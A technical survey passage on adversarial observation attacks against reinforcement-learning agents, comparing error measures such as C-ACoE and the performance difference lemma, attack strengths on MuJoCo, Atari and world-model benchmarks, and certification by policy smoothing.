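In their later paper, Belaire and colleagues replaced the worst neighbour with a belief and moved the sum to the attacked trajectory. Cumulative Adversarial Counterfactual Error (C-ACoE) is

$$\delta(s_o,b) = R(s_o,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s_o',\,b'}\left[\delta(s_o',b')\right],$$

where s_o and b are the reported state and the belief, as in ACoE, and R(b, a) is the reward for action a averaged over that belief. The next report s_o′ and the next belief b′ are the ones that the agent would have with the adversary present.

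Unlike CCER, C-ACoE can be negative. Suppose the agent always goes and the adversary always reports Blocked. If the reports were true, going would earn −20, but it actually earns 7 on average, so C-ACoE is −27.

Unrolling the recursion shows what C-ACoE measures. The R(b, a) terms add up to U(b), the attacked value, provided that the belief is correct. The R(s_o, a) terms add up to an apparent return, meaning what the agent would have earned if every report had been true:

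$$\delta(s_o,b) = W(s_o,b) - U(b), \qquad W(s_o,b) = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_{o,t},a_t)\right].$$

ACoE is V(s_o) − U(b), so using C-ACoE instead gives an error of exactly V(s_o) − W(s_o, b). This is the return the policy would earn from the reported state with no adversary, minus the return it appears to earn along the false reports.

When the adversary swaps the reports at the junction, the apparent return is 4.6, the average clean value of the reported states. The attacked return is 1.6, so C-ACoE is 3.0. This equals the average observed-state gap because the episode has only one decision.

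If the episode begins one step earlier, with a true report of the approach, ACoE and the return gap are both 7.8. C-ACoE is still 3.0, because the approach earns nothing with or without the attack. The difference of 4.8 is the clean value of 9.4 minus the apparent return of 4.6.

In practice, Belaire and colleagues compute the belief from the current report alone, using one of two constructions, A2B or A3B. C-ACoE then depends only on the report, and they show that its minimum satisfies a recursion of the kind DQN needs. But this belief is a guess about the adversary, and if it is wrong, the R(b, a) terms no longer add up to what the agent earns under attack. The trajectory may also differ from the one in the definition. Their pseudocode for the PPO version collects data by running the policy and includes no step that attacks it. If so, the sum runs along clean trajectories during training,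 as it does in CCER.

### The performance difference lemma

An exact breakdown of the return gap has existed since well before observation attacks. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the difference between the returns of any two policies equals a sum of advantages. Their aim was to guarantee that updating a policy would improve it. Chen and colleagues apply the result to an attack by taking π_ν as the other policy:

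$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu) = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The advantages are computed for the clean policy, but the states and actions come from the attacked agent. At each state the agent actually visits, the loss is how much worse its action is than following the clean policy from there. The return gap is the discounted sum of these losses.

The proof takes a few lines. Along an attacked trajectory, consider the quantity

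$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\right].$$

Each value after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves the discounted return of the attacked trajectory minus V^π(s₀), which averages to J(π_ν) − J(π). For a given state and action, the bracket averages to the advantage A^π(s_t, a_t). The sum of the advantages is therefore the attacked return minus the clean return, and reversing the sign gives the gap. A course note, *Performance Difference Lemma*, includes the version for fixed-length episodes as an exercise. In that version, the advantages depend on the time step, and the sum stops at the end of the episode.

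When the reports at the junction are swapped, the lost advantages are the true-state gaps of 6 and 24, and their weighted average is the return gap of 7.8. Adding the approach leaves the sum unchanged, and the three sums are then as follows.

| Sum | Trajectory | Loss counted at each step | Swapped junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCER | Clean | Reward in the reported state minus the lowest reward in a neighbouring state | 27 |
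| C-ACoE | Attacked, as reported | Reward in the reported state minus the average reward under the belief | 3.0 |
| Performance difference lemma | Attacked, as it really is | Minus the clean policy's advantage | 7.8 |

The lemma is exact because an advantage includes the value of the state the action leads to. If a false report causes a mistake that loses no reward for 50 steps and then ruins the episode, the lemma assigns the whole expected loss of return to the step with the mistake. For an agent with memory, V^π must also take the memory's contents as input. A false report can then reduce the return by corrupting the memory, even if it doesn't change the current action.

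The lemma is exact but lacks optimal substructure, as the side road shows. With normal driving, the side road has a clean value of 10, so the loss is 0 at the wrong turn and 1 from the attack on the side road. With slow driving, its clean value is only 5, so the loss is 5 at the wrong turn and 0 afterward. The totals of 1 and 5 are correct, but changing how the car drives later changes the loss recorded for the earlier turn.

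The regret that Rigter and colleagues study avoids this problem because its reference is the optimal policy, which stays the same whatever policy they evaluate. They replace CER's immediate rewards with a "Q-gap", the expected total cost of taking an action and then acting optimally, minus the cost of acting optimally from the start. The Q-gaps sum exactly to the regret. This result is the performance difference lemma with the optimal policy as the reference, although they derive it separately. When the uncertainties in different states and actions are independent, they can minimise worst-case regret exactly, one step at a time. The return gap instead compares a policy with itself, so its reference changes with the policy.

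The other difficulty is that the sum runs over the states visited under attack. Chen and colleagues point out that computing these accurately requires the environment's dynamics and an explicit adversary. Sampling attacked trajectories also works, but repeating this for every candidate adversary is expensive. They prove a limit on how far an attack can move the occupancy:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(d^\pi, d^{\pi_\nu}) \le \frac{\gamma L_P L_\pi r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

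D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. L_P limits how strongly the next state depends on the action, L_π limits how strongly the action depends on the observation, and r_max is the largest change the adversary can make to any input. Because the distance can never exceed 1, the bound on it is informative at γ = 0.99 only if the product L_P L_π r_max is below about 0.02. Chen and colleagues note that continuous control tasks often violate the assumption behind L_P.

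It is tempting to sum over the states of the clean trajectory instead, since those are easy to collect. Kakade and Langford called the difference between the two sets of states a "measure mismatch", and their bound for gradual policy updates shows when it matters. Suppose that an adversary interferes with probability α at each step. Let ℓ be the average loss of advantage from interference in the states the clean policy visits, and m the largest such loss in any state. Their theorem then gives

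$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu) \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left[\ell + \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right].$$

The second term in the bracket accounts for the change in visited states. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.18m when the adversary interferes once in a thousand steps, 0.99m when it interferes once in a hundred, and 1.98m when it interferes at every step. The exact lemma already implies that the whole bracket can be replaced by m. This correction for using clean states therefore reaches the worst possible loss when the adversary interferes about once every hundred steps.

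### How far C-ACoE can be from ACoE

Belaire and colleagues give their own bound on the error in C-ACoE. Let K be the highest clean value of any state. Let Ξ be the largest total variation distance, over all reports, beliefs and actions, between two distributions: the next state if the current report were true, P(· | s_o, a), and the next report under attack, P_ν(· | b, a). Their Theorem 3.2 states that

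$$\left|V(s_o) - U(b) - \delta(s_o,b)\right| \le \frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1-\gamma}.$$

To prove it, write both values as a reward now plus a discounted value later, subtract, and then add and subtract the clean value averaged over the next report. This gives

$$V(s_o) - U(b) = \left[R(s_o,a) - R(b,a)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\nu}\left[V(s_o') - U(b')\right] + \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{P_\nu}\left[V(s_o')\right]\right).$$

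The first two terms have the same form as the recursion for C-ACoE. The last term is the remainder, which C-ACoE leaves out. It depends on the difference in average clean value between two distributions whose distance is at most Ξ. Since clean values lie between 0 and K, each step contributes at most γKΞ. Later contributions are discounted, so the total is at most γKΞ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the bound.

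The approach to the junction has only one transition that matters and no discounting, so by this argument the error is at most KΞ. The true state is Clear with probability 0.9 and Blocked with probability 0.1. The swapped reports reverse these probabilities, so Ξ = 0.8. With K = 10, the bound is 8, while the actual error is 4.8. Replacing K with the spread of clean values at the junction, 10 − 4 = 6, gives the actual error exactly, since 6 × 0.8 = 4.8.

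Over longer episodes the bound quickly becomes too large to be useful. Belaire and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 100. With K = 100 the bound is

0.99 × 100 × Ξ / 0.01 = 9,900 Ξ.

If the two distributions differ by 1%, C-ACoE may be wrong by up to 99 on a scale of 100. A smaller K does not reduce the error relative to K, because the bound is always 99Ξ times K. Once Ξ exceeds about 1%, the bound allows an error larger than the highest value in the task.

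For many tasks Ξ equals 1, rather than being close to 1%. If the dynamics are deterministic, a given state and action lead to a single next state. If the adversary's next report differs from that state, even by one pixel, its distribution doesn't overlap with the true one, so the total variation distance is 1. The simulated robots in these papers move deterministically, so the bound for them can be 9,900.

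At the other extreme, Ξ is 0 and C-ACoE equals ACoE when the false reports develop exactly as the real world would have from the first false report. C-ACoE is therefore most reliable against an adversary whose false reports stay consistent with one another. The bound does not guarantee the same reliability against an adversary that lies briefly and then reports the truth, because the reports then jump to a state that the earlier ones did not lead to.

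Belaire and colleagues recognise that total variation treats near misses and distant ones alike, and they prove a second bound that uses the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. They assume that the clean value changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. They also assume that, for two states within ε of each other and the same action, the distributions of the next state are at most ξ apart. Then

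$$\left|V(s_o) - U(b) - \delta(s_o,b)\right| \le \frac{\gamma L(\xi+\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The true state may differ from the reported one, which moves the next state by at most ξ, and the adversary may then misreport that next state by at most ε. In a deterministic task where nearby states stay close together and have similar values, this bound can be far smaller than 9,900. With ε = ξ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 20L. The bound is less useful when L is large, which happens wherever a small change of state makes a large difference to the return.

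### A false sign at a fork

A delivery robot is at a fork between two one-way roads. The delivery point is at the end of one of them, and a sign shows which. The robot earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the delivery point, which takes 20 steps from the fork, and every other reward is 0. Its policy is to follow the sign. The adversary reverses the sign in the robot's observation once, at the fork, and leaves all later observations unchanged.

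The robot always earns its reward when the sign is true, but always takes the wrong road and earns nothing when the sign is reversed. The return gap is therefore the whole reward: 1 without discounting, or 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818 with γ = 0.99. The true-state and observed-state gaps are equal because the fork has the same clean value whichever way the sign points.

C-ACoE for this attack is 0 because it counts only rewards that the reports misrepresent, and this attack misrepresents none. At the fork, the reward is 0 whatever the sign shows and whichever way the robot turns, so the reported and true states have equal rewards. After the fork, the reports are true, so the rewards are equal there too. The apparent return W is also 0, because the robot's observations correctly show that it is on the wrong road.

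CCER does no better, since its penalty at the fork is also 0. The penalty remains 0 along the whole clean trajectory if states close to the delivery point give the same reward as the delivery point itself. If some nearby state gives no reward, CCER penalises the robot for arriving, because the observation of arrival might have been false. A robot that minimised CCER alone would then prefer never to deliver anything.

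The performance difference lemma gives the correct return gap of 0.818. At the fork, the wrong turn has an advantage of 0 − 0.818 = −0.818. Every later action is the one the clean policy would take in the true state, so the later advantages are 0.

Theorem 3.2 still holds, but its bound is too loose to be useful. The reported sign implies that the next state will be on the road to the delivery point, but the next report correctly shows the other road, so Ξ = 1. The highest value is K = 1, so the bound is 99 in a task where the return never exceeds 1. The Wasserstein version is little better. One step after the fork, the correct road has a value of 0.826 and the wrong road has a value of 0. L times the distance between these two states must therefore be at least 0.826, whatever that distance is, so the bound is at least 82.

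The example is extreme, but many tasks give rewards well after the decisions that lead to them. Belaire and colleagues found a related problem in Pong, where the score changes only when the ball gets past a paddle. RAD-DRN, their DQN-style agent trained on CCER, scored 21 without an attack and 14.0 under each of two attacks. RAD-PPO, which uses the same measure with a different learning algorithm, scored 20.1 and 20.8 under the same attacks. They suggest that RAD-DRN is limited where rewards are sparse or mostly similar, because its training examples are less informative when every action gets the same reward. Strictly, CCER's penalty is zero when the reward for one action is the same across neighbouring states, which is true of nearly every frame in Pong.

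They attribute RAD-PPO's better scores to PPO being a superior framework, but this explanation is incomplete, because an ordinary PPO agent fell to −20.0 and −19.0 under the same attacks. Something in RAD-PPO's training protected it, even though CCER should have been 0 most of the time.

Belaire and colleagues later trained DQN agents on C-ACoE, and these scored between 20.1 and 21.0 in Pong under attack. Their paper lists the older agent's score of 14.0 under the maximal action difference attack, but the earlier paper lists the same score under a learned worst-case adversary, so the old and new agents may not have faced the same attack. Neither paper compares CCER or C-ACoE with the trained agents' return gaps. The Pong scores are evidence that training on these sums can produce a robust agent in a task with sparse rewards, but not that the sums measured how much the attacks reduced return.

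### Whether the remainder is outside the agent's control

Belaire and colleagues divide ACoE into C-ACoE, which the agent can control, and an "uncontrollable" part, which they describe as a structural difference between how the world changes with and without the attack. If they are right, leaving the uncontrollable part out of training does no harm, because no policy could reduce it.

It is right about Ξ, which they define as a maximum over all reports, beliefs and actions. No choice of policy can lower a maximum that already includes every action. But Ξ appears only in the bound. The remainder itself is

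$$\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{P(\cdot \mid s_o,a)}\left[V(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{P_\nu(\cdot \mid b,a)}\left[V(s_o')\right]\right),$$

and it depends on the policy in two ways. The policy chooses the action a, and V is the policy's own value function, so it also depends on what the agent would do next.

Both can be changed at the fork. Suppose the adversary still lies only once, but there is also a ring road that reaches the delivery point in 30 steps, whichever side the delivery point is on. Suppose too that the two original roads are now two-way, so a robot that finds itself on the wrong one can turn round at once and arrive two steps late.

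| Policy | Clean return | Attacked return | Return gap | C-ACoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign and never turn round | 0.818 | 0 | 0.818 | 0 |
| Follow the sign but turn round on the wrong road | 0.818 | 0.802 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Take the ring road | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 | 0 |

Here the whole return gap lies in the remainder, and it is 0.818, 0.016 or 0 depending on the robot's policy. Belaire and colleagues minimise C-ACoE while maximising the clean value. This objective gives the first two policies the same score, although one loses everything to the attack and the other loses almost nothing. Both also score higher than the ring road, which no false sign can affect.

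Their Wasserstein bound is also a reason not to call the remainder uncontrollable. L measures how sharply the policy's value changes between nearby states, although they describe it as a property of the underlying system. With the same roads and the same adversary, the value drops from 0.826 to 0 between the two roads if the robot never turns round, but by only about 0.016 if it does.

CCER and C-ACoE could be repaired by replacing immediate rewards with action values, as in the Q-gaps of Rigter and colleagues. The loss at each step would be V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a), averaged over the belief about the true state. If the belief is correct, the sum of these losses along the attacked trajectory is exactly the return gap, and at the fork it separates all three policies. Many agents already have a critic that estimates V^π or Q^π, but its estimates are likely to be least accurate in states that the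 clean policy seldom visits, such as the wrong road, and an attack is likely to lead the agent to those states.

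## Bounding the worst-case gap with attacks and certificates

Researchers can't test every adversary within a perturbation budget, so they bound the worst-case gap from below and above. Any attack they try gives a lower bound, because the worst adversary does at least as much damage. A certificate gives an upper bound, because it is a proof that no adversary within the budget can lower the return by more than a stated amount.

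At the junction, the version of the critic attack that looks for a low V always reports Blocked and causes a gap of 5.4. This is a correct lower bound on the worst-case gap, which is 7.8. No episode can earn less than −20, so the gap cannot exceed 9.4 + 20 = 29.4. This upper bound is also correct, but too loose to be much use.

A lower bound from an attack is slightly uncertain because testers estimate it from a limited number of episodes. If they try several attacks and keep the largest estimated gap, it will tend to be too high, because this choice favors estimates that are high by chance. Running that attack again on fresh episodes removes this bias.

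### The strongest adversary as a learning problem

For a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues proved that the value under the worst adversary, Ṽ, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde V(s')\right].$$

This is the usual equation for an optimal agent, except that a minimum over reports replaces the maximum over actions. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for Ṽ shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ each time. In a small problem with known dynamics, this gives the worst-case gap exactly, so a separate certificate is unnecessary.

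In an example with three states, the adversary may report any state as any other. The policy that is best without an adversary receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100 with γ = 0.99. The worst adversary makes it choose the wrong action every time, so its return falls to 0 and its worst-case gap is 100. A policy that chooses at random has an expected return of 50 with or without the adversary.

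Even the simulated robot Hopper has 11 continuous sensor readings, so no one can list its states. Finding the worst report in the ε-ball is also a hard search, so attackers train a network to find it. In PA-AD, one part learns which change of action would do the most harm in the long run, and another searches the ball for a report that produces this change. When the observations are images, this leaves the network much less to learn, because there are far fewer actions than possible images. In theory, a perfectly trained PA-AD adversary lowers the agent's return as much as any adversary limited to the same ε-ball can.

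Training the adversary can fail, however, which makes a fragile agent look robust. Chen and colleagues trained each PA-AD adversary for a million steps, half as long as they had trained the agent it attacked. The result does not show whether longer training would have revealed a larger gap.

### How the choice of attack changes the result

Their tests on HalfCheetah show how much lower bounds can differ for a single agent. The table gives the return gap under four attacks for a PPO agent with no defence and a clean discounted return of 421.5.

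| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6.5 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 99.7 |
| Critic (lowest V) | 16.8 | 54.2 | 89.3 | 141.0 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | 84.8 | 196.9 | 259.4 | 304.4 |
| PA-AD | 83.2 | 253.5 | 321.2 | 399.2 |

At ε = 0.10, a tester who tried only random noise would conclude that the agent loses 9% of its return, but PA-AD causes a 60% loss. MAD needs no training, and it reduces the return by most of that amount at ε = 0.10 and by slightly more than PA-AD does at ε = 0.05.

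They also tested three agents with defences. SA-PPO is penalised during training for changing its actions when its observations change slightly, ATLA-PPO trains against a learned adversary, and WocaR-PPO trains on an estimate of its own worst-case value. The gaps on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.20 were as follows.

| Attack | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.7 | 0.9 | 17.4 | 7.1 |
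| Critic (lowest V) | 141.0 | 2.2 | 50.2 | 6.7 |
| MAD | 304.4 | 6.9 | 181.2 | 28.2 |
| PA-AD | 399.2 | 11.6 | 259.1 | 44.4 |

Every attack ranks the agents in the same order here, but on Hopper, with the same budget, the order depends on the attack. Under MAD, WocaR-PPO's return fell by 9.9 and ATLA-PPO's by 34.4, so WocaR-PPO looks more robust, as it does under random noise and the critic attack. Under PA-AD, WocaR-PPO's return fell by 151.7 and ATLA-PPO's by 136.8. That difference of 15 is small next to the spread in their attacked returns (43 and 65), so it does not establish that ATLA-PPO is better. But the jump from 9.9 to 151.7 is far too large to be noise. A tester who used only the three weaker attacks would have missed over 90% of the return WocaR-PPO can lose.

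The learned attack can fail too. Against WocaR-PPO on HalfCheetah, PA-AD caused a gap of 6.6 at ε = 0.05 but only 3.0 at ε = 0.10, slightly less than random noise did. The worst-case gap cannot shrink as the budget grows, because every report within 0.05 of the true state is also within 0.10, so the drop must come from poor training or chance. Any lower bound therefore also holds at larger budgets, and a tester should use it there whenever the attack at the larger budget does worse.

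In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with ε = 0.05. The agent earned 4,620 per episode without an attack. The critic attack lowered this by 30, random noise by 140 and MAD by 150, so the agent seemed robust. But the team's own attack, Robust Sarsa, lowered it by 3,706, or about 80%.

In the Robust Sarsa attack, the attacker watches the trained agent act and learns a new estimate of Q for its policy instead of using the critic from training. A penalty keeps this estimate from changing sharply when the action changes slightly. The attacker then searches for the false observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest estimated Q in the true state. The penalty matters because the search follows the gradient of the estimate, and the gradient of a jagged estimate is a poor guide to harmful actions. The Walker2d agent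 seemed robust only because the earlier attacks had followed poor gradients.

### The CartPole benchmark

Behzadan and Hsu already treated the search for the worst adversary as a reinforcement learning problem in 2019. Their adversary was a DQN agent that observed the state and the action the target was about to take. It lost 1 point each time it interfered, and at the end of the episode it received 500 minus the target's score.

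An attack budget is too large for comparing agents if it lets the adversary remove nearly all of every agent's return. Without a cap on perturbations, the adversaries did this to all three targets. A cap of ten made little difference because the adversaries needed fewer perturbations than that. Only a cap of five produced losses different enough to rank the targets.

These losses are neither lower nor upper bounds on the gap from a real observation attack. They may overstate the gap because the adversary can force an action even when no small change to the observation would produce it. But Behzadan and Hsu also note that the adversary's training may not find the best strategy, in which case the losses could understate the gap. The experiment does not show which error is larger.

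The figures for a cap of five have a further problem, because the published reward rule penalizes perturbations beyond the fifth but doesn't prevent them. It deducts 1 point from the adversary's reward for each of the first five perturbations and 5 points for each one after that. Against A2C, five perturbations gain the adversary about 224 points, for a net reward of 224 − 5 = 219. Eight gain about 490, for a net reward of 490 − (5 + 15) = 470, so a well-trained adversary would exceed the cap. The reported losses come from the point in training when the adversary was using five perturbations, so a stricter test might give different figures.

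Behzadan and Hsu also found that their adversaries interfered mostly in the first few steps, and took this as evidence against the view that attacks work best near the end of an episode. This evidence is weak because a target that loses 491 of 500 points has survived only nine steps, which leaves a successful adversary no late steps in which to interfere.

### An upper bound from the change in actions

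If false reports barely change what a policy does, they cannot do much harm. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound that holds for every state:

$$V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s) \le \alpha \max_{s'}\max_{\hat s \in B(s')} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s'),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

D_TV is the total variation distance between action distributions. It is 0 for a policy that ignores its observations, so the bound correctly gives such a policy a gap of 0. At the junction, the reports change the action completely, so the distance is 1. With only one decision, γ can be set to 0, giving α = 2 × 20 = 40. The largest true-state gap at the junction is 24.

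Over long episodes the constant becomes enormous. With γ = 0.99,

α = 2 × (1 + 0.99 / 0.0001) × max|R| = 19,802 max|R|.

Returns lie between −100 max|R| and 100 max|R|, so no gap can exceed 200 max|R|. The bound is therefore uninformative once the distance exceeds 200 / 19,802, or about 1%. If rewards are never negative, the limit is about 0.5%. The bound is useful only for a policy whose action probabilities stay almost fixed in every state and for every allowed report.

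α is large because the bound in effect assumes that a changed action at any step could reduce the return by the largest possible gap. With γ = 0.99, that gap is 200 max|R| and the discount weights over an episode sum to about 100, so α is roughly 20,000 max|R|. Most mistakes reduce the return far less, because the agent can usually carry on afterwards.

The performance difference lemma allows a tighter version. Let c be the largest difference between the best and worst action values in any one state. The expected loss at a single step is then at most c times the distance, so

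$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu) \le \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

In the three-state example, the clean policy loses only one point when it takes a wrong action, the point it would have earned at that step, so c = 1. The tighter bound is 100, which is exactly the gap, while the original bound is 19,802. However, c depends on the true action values in every state. A trained critic only estimates these values, so a bound computed from its estimates is not a certificate.

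### Certifying actions

A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so D_TV is 1 if an allowed report can change that action and 0 otherwise. The bound is then either 0 or useless. Convex relaxation can sometimes prove that no allowed report changes the action. It computes a range that contains every output the network could produce for inputs in the ε-ball, and the proof succeeds if the chosen action has the highest value throughout that range.

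Zhang and colleagues measured how often this worked over 50 episodes of four Atari games, with ε = 1/255. In Pong, they could certify the action in every frame for an agent trained with the same relaxation. If the adversary can't change any action, the attacked episode is identical to the clean one, so the worst-case gap for these episodes is 0.

A second Pong agent, trained against PGD attacks instead, also scored a perfect 21 with and without the attack, but none of its actions could be certified. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so we know only that this agent's worst-case gap lies between 0 and 42. The agent may be as robust as the first, or a better attack may make it lose every point.

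Even a high certification rate may not give a useful upper bound on the return gap. In the game BankHeist, 98.4% of actions could be certified, and in RoadRunner 47.5%. One uncertified frame can be enough for an adversary to send the agent into states that never occurred in the clean episodes, and its actions in those states have not been checked. The RoadRunner agent scored about 44,600 without an attack and about 44,700 under PGD with either 10 or 50 search steps. The attacks therefore give a lower bound of about zero on its gap, and the partial certification gives no useful upper bound.

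Error rates can be certified for image classifiers, but in 2020 one group of researchers considered it impossible to certify the return in most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. Within two years, other researchers had found a way to do so by changing the policy.

### Certifying returns by adding noise

In policy smoothing, the defender adds random noise to every observation before the agent receives it. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses the version that Kumar, Levine and Feizi published in 2022. CROP, by Wu and colleagues, certifies returns in a similar way.

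The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An adversary that moves the observations by a distance τ also moves the centre of this distribution by τ. If τ is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily, so no event can become much more or less likely. Earning at least a certain return is one such event. If the noisy agent does so with probability p when no one attacks it, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

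$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An adversary can react to what the noise has done so far in the episode, so the proof for image classifiers does not carry over directly. Kumar and colleagues extended it to cover this.

To certify an agent, Wang and colleagues run it for 10,000 noisy episodes and sort the returns from lowest to highest, r₁ to r_m. For each r_i, they compute p_i, a cautious estimate of the probability of earning at least that much. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, their general method subtracts about 1.4 percentage points from the observed share. For returns that are never negative, and with r₀ = 0, the expected return under attack is then at least

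$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i - r_{i-1})\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right).$$

The tester needs no model of the environment and no access to the network's weights. Running the agent is enough.

Suppose an agent plays single rounds of Pong, where a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and wins 90% of rounds with the noise. Against an adversary with τ = σ, it is guaranteed to win at least 61%. The guarantee falls to 24% with τ = 2σ and to 4% with τ = 3σ. More noise would make τ/σ smaller, but it would also make the agent play worse. If doubling σ lowered its win rate to 75%, the guarantee would fall from 61% to 57% against the first adversary but rise from 24% to 37% against the second.

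The certificate applies only to the agent with the noise. If the same agent won every round without noise, smoothing would lower its win rate by 10 percentage points even without an attack. With τ = σ, the certified limit on the noisy policy's return gap is 0.90 − 0.61 = 0.29, and its return under attack is guaranteed to be at most 0.39 below the original policy's clean return. Neither limit applies to the original policy, which could still lose every round under the same attack. Wang and colleagues point out that the certified return is usually well below what the same agent earns without noise, and that it falls quickly towards zero as τ grows.

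CAMP is a training method for agents that will run with this noise. It widens the difference between the estimated values of the agent's best and second-best actions, so that noise changes the action less often. Compared with the usual approach of training the agent on noisy observations, CAMP brought the largest improvement in a version of CartPole where the agent sees the last five observations. With σ = 0.4, it doubled the certified return for τ between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did clearly better in a simulated motorway task, but the gains in Atari games were smaller. CAMP works only for agents with a fixed list of actions, so it does not apply to HalfCheetah or the other simulated robots.

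The budget τ also differs from ε by covering the whole episode. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs, and the adversary may spread those changes over hundreds of steps or make them all in one. An Atari image of 84 × 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, so changing each by one step of brightness uses a budget of √7,056 = 84. The largest budget that Wang and colleagues gave their own attacks on Atari agents was 89.25 on this scale, barely enough to change one frame as much as Zhang and colleagues' adversary, with ε = 1/255, may change every frame. A certificate for this budget therefore gives almost no information about the usual Atari attacks.

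Wang and colleagues also attacked their agents, which earned higher returns than their certificates guaranteed. This is expected if the certificates are correct, but part of the difference comes from the weakness of the attack, which spent its budget from the first step onward instead of saving it for the steps that matter most. The attack as they describe it also involves no smoothing noise. If they ran it that way, the attacked returns and the certificates belong to different policies and do not give lower and upper bounds on the same worst-case gap.

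### Attacks on world models

*ARB4WM* provides a broader set of lower bounds for agents that plan with a learned world model. It tests four agents from the Dreamer family on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. These agents learn a compact internal state from camera images and predict how that state will change. The adversary has full access to the network and can change each pixel by up to ε, using either a single step or a ten-step search.

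Five attacks aim at different parts of the agent:

| Attack | What it tries to do | Times it was the strongest, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Value suppression | Lower the critic's estimate of the state's value | 32 |
| Policy entropy | Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Policy divergence | Move the action distribution away from the clean one | 12 |
| Latent drift | Move the internal state away from the clean one | 4 |
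| Dynamics consistency | Make the internal state disagree with the model's own prediction | 4 |

The 80 cases pair each of four agents with each of 20 tasks. Policy divergence has the same objective as MAD, the standard choice for simulated robots, but it was the strongest attack in only 15% of cases. Value suppression was most often the strongest, although Zhang and colleagues had called its objective the wrong target. Testing with value suppression alone would still have underestimated the damage in 60% of cases. All five attacks choose each image without planning ahead, so a learned adversary like PA-AD might do more harm than any of them.

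The benchmark scores each agent by the area under the curve of its attacked return against ε, which amounts to its average return over the range of budgets. It divides this area by a fixed constant, 1,000 for the control tasks and 1 for the success rates in MetaWorld. The score's name, "clean-normalized", is misleading because the constant does not depend on the agent's clean return. On a control task, an agent that earns 859 with or without an attack would score 0.859, not 1.

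Subtracting the score from the clean return on the same scale gives the average return gap over the budgets. For the dynamics-consistency attack on the ten control tasks, this changes the order of the agents:

| Agent | Clean return ÷ 1,000 | Area score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 0.929 | 0.421 | 0.508 |
| Dreamer | 0.943 | 0.402 | 0.541 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.903 | 0.382 | 0.521 |
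| Dreamer-Pro | 0.859 | 0.301 | 0.558 |

Dreamer scores higher than Dreamer-InfoNCE only because its clean return was higher, since it lost slightly more to the attack. R2-Dreamer is best and Dreamer-Pro worst on both measures, which agrees with their places in the benchmark's overall averages. These averages combine weak and strong attacks, so they understate the damage an adversary could do by choosing the best attack for each task.

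On four of the control tasks, the benchmark also varied the timing of the attack. Under the dynamics-consistency attack, Dreamer scored 0.585 when the adversary altered every frame, 0.748 when it altered only the first half of the episode and 0.802 when it altered only the second half. When the adversary altered every fourth frame, Dreamer scored 0.950, close to its 0.966 under random noise at the same rate. *ARB4WM* attributes the difference between the two halves to false information that stays in the agent's memory after the attack stops. This is plausible, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because a robot that falls over early loses reward over more of the episode.

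### Attacks that adapt to a defence

A lower bound can become very loose once the defender changes the agent. Suppose the defender compresses each image before the agent sees it. The compression and the network together form a new policy with its own worst-case gap. The compression may remove perturbations designed for the network alone, so rerunning the old attack can make the new policy look safe. An adaptive attack searches for new perturbations against the compression and network together.

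*ARB4WM* tests three such defences, which are JPEG compression, a median filter that smooths out isolated pixels, and added random noise. The adaptive attacker computes its gradients through the defence, using an approximation where the defence has no usable gradient. For each attack, the benchmark calculates a recovery score:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{\text{defended return} - \text{undefended return}}{\text{clean return} - \text{undefended return}}.$$

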